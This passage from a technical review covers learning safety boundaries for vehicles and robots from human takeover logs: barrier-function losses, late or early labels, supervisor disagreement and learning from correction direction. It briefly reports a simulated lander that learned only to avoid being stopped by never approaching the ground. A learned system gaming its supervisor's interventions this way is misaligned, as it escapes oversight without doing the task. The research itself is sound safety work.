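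This is linear in $d$, so it reaches its minimum on a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or a large flat side. The face is a single point if the supervisor takes over whenever the robot departs from the best policy, but it is large if the supervisor objects to only one action in one state. Many of the policies on a large face may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. They also prove that when a face contains several policies, no rule for choosing one is right for every task, because some reward function would always favour a different policy.

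They demonstrate the problem with a simulated lunar lander, which the supervisor stops if it descends too fast near the ground. A lander that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground, so the supervisor had no reason to stop it. Another lander was also penalized for departing from its earlier policy, which was copied from demonstrations and partly competent. That lander learned to land.

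An action that prompts no takeover itself can still be off the face, because it leads to states where a takeover is unavoidable. The safe set similarly excludes states from which a crash is unavoidable. If the supervisor in the braking example never changes their mind, a takeover is inevitable once they decide on it, 0.8 seconds before they take over. A car that learned perfectly to avoid takeovers would therefore brake before the supervisor decides, and would find the comfort edge without anyone estimating the latency.

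In practice, delay makes this much harder to learn. Pronovost and colleagues tested the lander with late, false (without cause) and missed takeovers. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Supervisor's errors | Avoiding takeovers only | Also staying close to the earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 to 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Takeovers 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Takeovers 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
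| False takeover in 80% of runs | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| False takeover in 99% of runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 80% chance of missing each bad step | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 99% chance of missing each bad step | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The results in the middle column varied widely between training runs, so small differences there mean little. False takeovers harmed the second method most, because each one ends the run, leaving no data on what would have come later.

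The test with missed takeovers is less severe than it looks because the simulated supervisor, unlike a distracted person, missed each step independently. Even with a 99% chance of missing each step, it would have a 63% chance of taking over at least once in 100 consecutive bad steps. Pronovost and colleagues used programs as the supervisors in all these experiments so that they could control the errors precisely.

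The second method's robustness also limits what we can learn about a boundary from its results. The lander succeeded about 99% of the time both with prompt takeovers and with takeovers 64 steps late, so we can infer almost nothing from its success rate about where the takeovers happened. Much of its landing skill came from its earlier policy. In another test, the supervisor was strict enough to object to descent speeds that an expert lander uses. The lander then learned to descend more slowly than the expert, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. An overcautious supervisor can thus produce a robot that performs well but stays far inside the true boundary.

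### When supervisors disagree

Each simulated supervisor followed one rule throughout training, but a real log often combines takeovers by several people. To find out how much these people differ, researchers have to show them the same behaviour. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four scenarios, the robot eventually got stuck or failed to continue. Participants could take over once per scenario by setting a new destination, which ended the recording.

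The 11 novices took over significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users, who tended to wait until closer to the planned failure. Novices reacted to visible signs such as a stop or a nearby wall. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more experienced people knew the robot might recover without help. The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values of 0.002 and 0.003 indicate, because the analysis appears to treat the 108 takeovers as independent, although each person contributed four.

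If this pattern holds for dangerous situations, the comfort edge moves as a supervisor gains experience. A boundary trained on new operators would then be more cautious than one trained on veterans. The later takeovers would not necessarily be better, since experienced people may know the machine's limits or may trust it too much.

Two studies of software agents, programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, suggest that people agree more about whether to step in than about when. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three people review the same 56 actions by an agent that was fixing a bug. With identical written instructions, they marked 8, 6 and 15 actions as moments to step in. No action was marked by all three, and their agreement was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement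 and 0 is chance). In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), two reviewers agreed almost perfectly about which of 60 episodes needed someone to step in (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, on a similar scale). The failures in the second study may have been more obvious, and Modgil's result comes from a single run. In both studies, people reviewed finished recordings, without the time pressure of a live takeover.

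When supervisors take over at different distances, a model that treats them as one person can infer that the car becomes safer for part of its approach to the truck. Suppose a cautious person takes over 30 metres before the true edge and a bold one 10 metres before it, and they supervise equally many approaches. Half of the runs end at 30 metres. The bold supervisor oversees all the runs that continue, and does nothing for the next 20 metres. A flexible model that sees only the car's state would learn that the chance of a takeover is 50% at 30 metres, zero at 20 metres and 100% at 10 metres.

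Showing both people the same complete recordings removes that effect, but a single threshold is still misleading. Between 30 and 10 metres, the cautious person wants to take over and the bold person doesn't. The threshold with the fewest errors would be at 30 metres if the cautious person reviewed 60% of the recordings, and at 10 metres if the bold person did. The estimated boundary would depend on who reviewed more recordings, and neither threshold would describe both people.

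A better model gives each person their own threshold and treats those thresholds as a sample from a wider group. The estimate for one person is then a weighted average of their own takeovers and the group's. After $n$ takeovers, the person's own average gets the weight

$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\omega^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within one person and $\omega^2$ is the variance between people. If the 61% and 35% that Mole and colleagues attributed to variation within and between drivers are shares of the variance, one takeover gets a weight of 36%, four get 70% and ten get 85%. A few takeovers per person would therefore be enough to improve on a pooled threshold, though not to pin down an individual's.

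Methods that learn from takeovers have rarely treated people this way. McPherson and colleagues fitted a separate safe set to each supervisor but did not model the group. Korkmaz and Bıyık used one effort constant per task, and Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all eight participants. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* considers differences between users, but it predicts how much a person's help will improve the robot's work, not the point at which they would take over.

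Some of the progress model's errors may therefore come from disagreement between people. It's impossible to tell how many from the data, because each participant supervised a robot that was learning from their own corrections, so no two people saw the same behaviour. Jiang and colleagues solved that problem by using recordings, but collected only four takeovers per person. An experiment in which every participant watched the same large set of recordings more than once could separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency.

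## What happens when takeover labels are used to fit a barrier function

An engineer can turn a takeover log into a safety filter by labelling its states safe or unsafe and training a control barrier function on them. The filter then brakes or steers at the learned boundary, so labelling errors cause driving errors.

### What a takeover supplies to the training loss

The usual training loss has three terms. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, write it in a form equivalent to

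$$L = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{safe}}[-h(x)]_+ + \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{\text{unsafe}}[h(x)]_+ + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{safe}}[-\dot h(x,u) - \alpha(h(x))]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The first term penalises negative values of $h$ on the $N_s$ safe samples, and the second penalises positive values on the $N_u$ unsafe ones. The third penalises $h$ for falling faster than the rate condition allows. *Learning to Nudge* (2026) uses the same three terms for robots that work in dense clutter.

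A function that is zero everywhere makes all three terms zero, as it did for Expert Intervention Learning. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues divide $h$ by its average over a set of safe states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) instead requires $h$ to be at least a fixed margin above or below zero.

| Term | What it needs | What a takeover log offers | What the engineer has to assume |
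|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | States with an escape | States the supervisor let pass | The supervisor was watching and not late |
| Unsafe | States with no escape | States at takeover | Supervisors act at the true edge |
| Rate | The dynamics and the best available control | The supervisor's response | The response was as good as possible |

Strictly speaking, a log in which every takeover succeeded contains no unsafe states, because escape was still possible from each one. An engineer who labels the takeover states unsafe is therefore fitting the barrier function to where supervisors intervene instead of to the boundary of the safe set.

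The labelling rule in *BarrierFormer* (2026) would label the same state differently. It labels a state safe if that state and the next 32 steps are free of collisions, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. After a successful takeover, those steps are free of collisions because the person stepped in, so the takeover state would be labelled safe. This label is correct for the true boundary of the safe set, but it leaves out the supervisor's warning.

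The rate term needs a control as well as a state. Before a takeover, the log contains the automation's actions, which may have caused the trouble. The definition of a barrier function requires only that some available control satisfies the condition, so Yu and colleagues train a second network to find the safest action and use that action in the rate term. The supervisor's braking could be used instead, but if the supervisor brakes at half strength, the car will seem to need twice the stopping distance it actually needs.

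Because the loss averages safe and unsafe samples separately, each unsafe sample has more weight when unsafe samples are rare. Suppose a log has 10,000 safe states and 500 unsafe ones, and a small region contains 100 of the safe and 20 of the unsafe. The region holds 1% of the safe samples and 4% of the unsafe ones, so the first two terms push $h$ towards negative values there, even though five in six of the region's samples are labelled safe.

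### The rate condition in the braking example

With $d$ for the distance to the truck, a function that is zero at the recorded takeovers in the braking example is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{16} - 20 + 0.8v.$$

When the car brakes as hard as it can, $d - v^2/16$ stays constant, because the distance to the truck and the stopping distance shrink equally fast. But $0.8v$ shrinks by 6.4 metres every second, so $h$ does too. The rate condition does not allow $h$ to fall on the boundary, so it fails at all three speeds in the log, including the two at which the takeovers came early enough.

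The cause is a conflict between labels at different speeds. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 54 metres from the truck. The supervisor has not taken over yet, so this state is labelled safe. Under full braking, the car slows to 10 metres per second over the next 50 metres, which leaves it 4 metres from the truck. Supervisors take over at 18.25 metres when the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, so the second state is labelled unsafe. No function can be positive at the first state and negative at the second while satisfying the rate condition in between.

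Training then settles on a compromise that depends on the weights of the terms and the number of samples at each speed. A safer choice is to label the takeover states unsafe and leave the states before them unlabelled. A car at 30 metres per second then has to start braking early enough to be at least 18.25 metres from the truck when its speed reaches 10 metres per second. The early takeovers at low speed thus correct for the late ones at high speed, placing the boundary for this car 68.25 metres from the truck, 12 metres before the true edge.

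This correction requires knowing the real braking strength, but not defining the keep-out set. It could therefore help with a robot whose movements are well understood but whose failures are hard to specify. But it does not detect every late label. If every takeover came 4 metres beyond the edge, regardless of speed, $h$ would stay constant under full braking and the rate condition would hold all the way into the truck. Only labels from actual collisions would reveal the error.

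Labels that are early by a constant distance cause no such conflict. With the latency corrected, for example, the boundary lies 20 metres before the true edge at every speed. Full braking keeps $h$ constant there, so the function is a valid barrier with a smaller safe set. But the car can never come within 20 metres of the truck, even at walking pace, so it can't join a queue behind it.

The uncorrected function has another fault at low speed. Below 6.4 metres per second, $h$ rises as the car speeds up, so a filter that acts to raise $h$ would accelerate the car. The log contains no such speeds, and a neural network might extrapolate differently. But Vamsi and colleagues found a similar reversal in their simulated race car. At 6 metres per second the front tyres reached their limit, the effect of steering on the wall barrier changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall.

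### From a misplaced boundary to a collision

Suppose a filter brakes fully at the learned boundary and has no delay of its own. If the boundary is 4 metres too early, the car stops 4 metres sooner than necessary, but if it is 4 metres too late, the car hits the truck at 8 metres per second. A boundary $e$ metres too late gives an impact speed of $4\sqrt{e}$ metres per second, so being even 1 metre late leads to a collision at 4 metres per second. Noise that moves the boundary equally often in either direction leaves its average position correct, but half of the resulting filters crash.

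A planner can make this worse by favouring routes that pass through the late errors. Suppose a robot can pass a table on either side, and the learned boundary is 5 centimetres too far from the table on the left and 5 centimetres too close on the right. The shortest route that the filter allows will probably be on the right.

The damage also depends on how quickly the filter lets $h$ fall. If $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$, a car at constant speed $v$ starts braking when $h = v/\kappa$. With the uncorrected function and $\kappa$ at 1 per second, a car at 30 metres per second starts braking 30 metres before the learned boundary and 26 metres before the true edge. The filter brakes gently at first. If it switches to full braking once the rate condition requires more deceleration than the brakes can provide, and holds the brakes on, the car stops about 8 metres short of the truck. With $\kappa$ at 10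 per second, braking starts only 3 metres before the learned boundary, which is 1 metre beyond the true edge, and the car hits the truck at 4 metres per second or more. Tests with a low $\kappa$ could therefore hide a dangerous boundary until someone raises $\kappa$ to make the car less hesitant.

Safe and unsafe labels specify only the sign of $h$, but the start of braking depends on the size of $h$. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a method that trains a classifier on safe and failed states and computes a safety value function from its output. The paper proves an upper bound on the value function's steepness that grows in proportion to the classifier's steepness. A classifier that jumps from safe to unsafe at the takeover could therefore lead to a filter that acts abruptly.

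Some filters also hide a failure of the rate condition. The filter built by Vamsi and colleagues can relax its barrier conditions at a penalty, but not its limits on steering and acceleration. It found a solution at all 74,590 control steps for which they recorded diagnostics. With late labels, such a filter would keep issuing commands even when none of them could prevent a crash. Logging how far the filter relaxed its conditions would give an engineer some warning.

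### Labels and margins in the racing study

Vamsi and colleagues took their labels from simulated manoeuvres, without involving a supervisor. From each sampled state $x$, they simulated a library of 22 manoeuvres: three levels of braking combined with six ways of steering, plus four swerves at full throttle. If $c_\mu(x)$ is the smallest clearance during manoeuvre $\mu$, the label is

$$y = \tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\max_\mu c_\mu(x)\right),$$

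where $s$ sets the scale. The label is positive if at least one manoeuvre avoids the obstacle. Adding manoeuvres can only raise the maximum, so the labelled safe set grows toward the true one.

This is how they found that a collision was already unavoidable in 2.60% of the states clear of the obstacle. At 1 metre per second the learned boundary almost coincides with the obstacle, while at 5 metres per second it extends about 1.5 metres farther along the car's approach. A network trained only on whether the car was touching something would have missed that region, but the races did not include such a network. The rival filter also assumed a simpler vehicle, so its 70 unsafe runs don't show how much the labels alone contributed.

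The trained network gave the right sign for 99.7% of states near obstacles and 99.4% near walls. To allow for the remaining errors, the filter requires $h \ge \eta$ instead of $h \ge 0$. The researchers chose $\eta$ using the *false-safe rate*, the share of held-out unsafe states that the network scores above the threshold.

| Margin $\eta$ | False-safe rate, obstacles | False-safe rate, walls |
|---|---|---|
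| 0 | 1.70% | 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 0.076% | 0.038% |
| 0.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

They used 0.2, the smallest value they tried at which no held-out unsafe state was classified as safe. The held-out labels came from the same learned model of the car as the training labels, so this check could not detect an error in that model. The races were a separate check because they used the simulator's own dynamics.

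An engineer could choose a margin in the same way using held-out takeovers, but those would be as late as the ones used for training. Suppose takeover positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The earliest of 100 held-out takeovers is typically about 2.5 metres before the average, so the engineer needs a margin of 2.5 metres to bring the false-safe rate to zero. At 30 metres per second, the boundary is then still 1.5 metres beyond the true edge, and a filter that brakes only at the boundary hits the truck at 4.9 metres per second. If the standard deviation were 2 metres, the same procedure would give a margin of 5 metres, which happens to be enough. Like the two-standard-deviation rule that McPherson and colleagues proposed, this margin depends on how much takeovers vary and not on their average delay.

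The sample would also be small. Finding no false-safe states among 100 independent takeovers would rule out only false-safe rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence, and that rate is measured against the supervisors' labels.

### Learning with uncertain labels

Engineers can leave some states unlabelled. Yu and colleagues trained barriers on recordings of a robot avoiding obstacles. In the recordings that ended in a collision, they labelled only the collision state as unsafe and left the nine steps before it unlabelled. Those nine steps lasted 1.8 seconds in simulation and 1.35 seconds on the real robot.

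Later in training, the method labels these states itself. For each one, it predicts the next state under the safest action its second network can find. If the current barrier scores that next state as safe, and another network classifies it as similar to the training data, the method labels the original state safe. Otherwise, it labels the original state unsafe. The similarity check keeps the method from relying on the barrier's scores for unfamiliar states.

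For the test on a real robot, the researchers drove it by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, with about 25 minutes of deliberate failures. The trained filter then succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for a barrier trained the standard way. The two methods also apply the rate term differently, so better labels may explain only part of the gap. A conventional navigation program succeeded in 26 runs, which is too close to 28 to show which is better.

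With takeover logs, the same approach would spare the engineer from deciding whether the last second before a takeover was good or bad. But it has to start from states that are certainly unsafe, such as collisions, and most takeovers happen while the car can still avoid a collision. Starting from takeovers, the method would at best find the states from which the car can avoid prompting a takeover.

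Yang and Sibai infer labels from expert demonstrations. They assume that the engineer knows how the expert would drive if safety didn't matter, and look for places where the expert departs from that behaviour. They then train a network to score how likely it is that the expert avoids each state, and label states that score above a threshold as unsafe.

In a simulated quadrotor task, 17.1% of runs crashed when the barrier was trained on these inferred labels, compared with 1.5% when it was trained on the correct labels. The gap was much smaller for a simulated car, at 1.8% compared with 0.3%. Results were highly sensitive to the threshold, which the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task. The method may also mark safe states as forbidden if the expert avoided them unnecessarily.

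### Learning from the direction of a correction

Labels are unnecessary if the supervisor's response shows which way the robot should have gone. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* uses this information to learn a safety constraint. The robot repeatedly plans a short motion $\xi$ that minimises a known cost $J$ while keeping $g_\theta(\xi)$ negative. The constraint $g_\theta$ is a weighted sum of known features, and the robot has to learn the weights $\theta$. The planner combines cost and constraint into

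$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma \ln(-g_\theta(\xi)),$$

which rises steeply as the plan approaches the boundary. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the planner values staying away from it.

When a person corrects the robot in direction $a$, the method assumes that the correction lowers $B$ under the weights the person has in mind. It also assumes that the current plan is still safe in that person's view. The robot therefore keeps only the weights that satisfy

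$$\langle a, \nabla B(\xi,\theta)\rangle \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad g_\theta(\xi) < 0.$$

Both conditions are linear in the weights, so each correction cuts the space of remaining weights along flat planes. The robot then uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside what is left. The next cut passes through that centre, which guarantees that it removes at least $1/r$ of the volume when there are $r$ weights. If the acceptable weights contain a ball of radius $\rho$, the number of corrections is at most

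$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(\tau_r\rho^r/\text{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)} \right\rceil,$$

where $\Theta_0$ is the initial space of weights and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a unit ball in $r$ dimensions.

For a simulated pendulum whose constraint has two weights, the formula gives a bound of 16 corrections. The researchers report 17.28, apparently because they left out $\tau_r$. Over 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed an average of 11.8. The bound is much less informative for larger problems. In a game where people taught a drone to fly through a gate, the constraint had 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. If the acceptable weights fill a ball with a radius of 10, the bound is about 1,200 corrections.

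People needed far fewer corrections. Fifteen participants played ten trials each of the drone game and of a similar game with a robot arm, with at most 25 corrections per trial. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both games, after an average of 15.7 corrections with the drone and 16.5 with the arm. With a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded in 84.0% of trials after about seven corrections. A trial succeeded if the robot did the task, which does not require an accurate boundary everywhere. The drone's targets were all above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and the learned boundary matched only that edge.

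Early corrections do little harm to this method because it does not treat them as points on the boundary. In the pendulum simulation, the researchers varied how far from the boundary corrections could come, and the method found the right constraint every time. A comparison method, which they adapted from work by Poletti and colleagues on learning from people's stop signals, failed when corrections came far from the boundary. But the simulated corrections always pointed in the right direction.

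Late corrections cause a more serious problem. The condition $g_\theta(\xi) < 0$ treats the current motion as safe, and the researchers justify this by arguing that correcting a vehicle after it has crashed is useless. But in the braking example, the supervisor takes over before any crash, when the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and is already 4 metres past the true edge. If the constraint applies to the car's current state, that takeover rules out every boundary more than 52.25 metres from the truck, including the true edge at 56.25 metres and the supervisor's own comfort edge at 76.25 metres.

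A mistaken correction can have the same effect, because the robot never restores weights it has eliminated. Suppose the only unknown is the supervisor's margin, which is 20 metres, and the robot starts with a range of 0 to 64. It tries 32, and the supervisor correctly signals "closer", which leaves 0 to 32. It tries 16, and the supervisor signals "closer" again by mistake, which leaves 0 to 16. Even if every later correction is right, the robot tries 8, 12, 14 and 15, and never gets past 16.

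The guarantee fails when a mistaken cut removes the person's intended weights from the space, because its proof requires them to remain there. The method checks for a badly chosen initial space by looking for a final estimate close to that space's outer limits, so an estimate of 16 in a range of 0 to 64 would pass. The robot may still do its task acceptably with slightly wrong weights, but the researchers found that mistaken cuts were the main cause of failure in the user studies.

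A voting rule can tolerate some mistakes. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies one to a related problem, learning what a person wants from their choices between pairs of motions. In its example with three answers per batch, the robot keeps any reward weights consistent with at least two of them, so a single false answer can't eliminate the right weights. But if every takeover in a batch is late for the same reason, all the labels are wrong in the same way and the vote can't correct them.

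### Filters fitted directly to takeovers

No one appears to have published a barrier function fitted directly to human takeovers, with or without a noise model, although such work may exist under another name. The closest work is by McPherson and colleagues, who fitted safety value functions to takeovers and modeled the noise as normally distributed. The stop-signal method also uses an explicit probability, which rises toward the boundary. Safe MPC Alignment assumes only that corrections point the right way on average.

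Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, fit a different part of the filter to people's preferences. Their filter never overrides the person flying the robot. It calculates a safe command and pushes on the control handle in proportion to the difference from the person's own command. Afterwards, the person watches a recording and marks how strong the push should have been at a few moments. The method fits the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ in the rate condition

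$$\ddot h \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot h,$$

which is the version for a robot controlled through its acceleration. The boundary itself comes from the known positions of obstacles.

This division of work would also suit takeovers. In the braking example, a filter whose boundary is the true edge and which uses $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ starts braking $1/\kappa$ seconds before the edge. Setting $\kappa$ to 0.5 could therefore give a supervisor the 2-second margin they want, while the boundary stays where a braking test puts it. An error in the supervisor's takeovers would then make braking start too early or too late for comfort, but would not move the boundary beyond the true edge.
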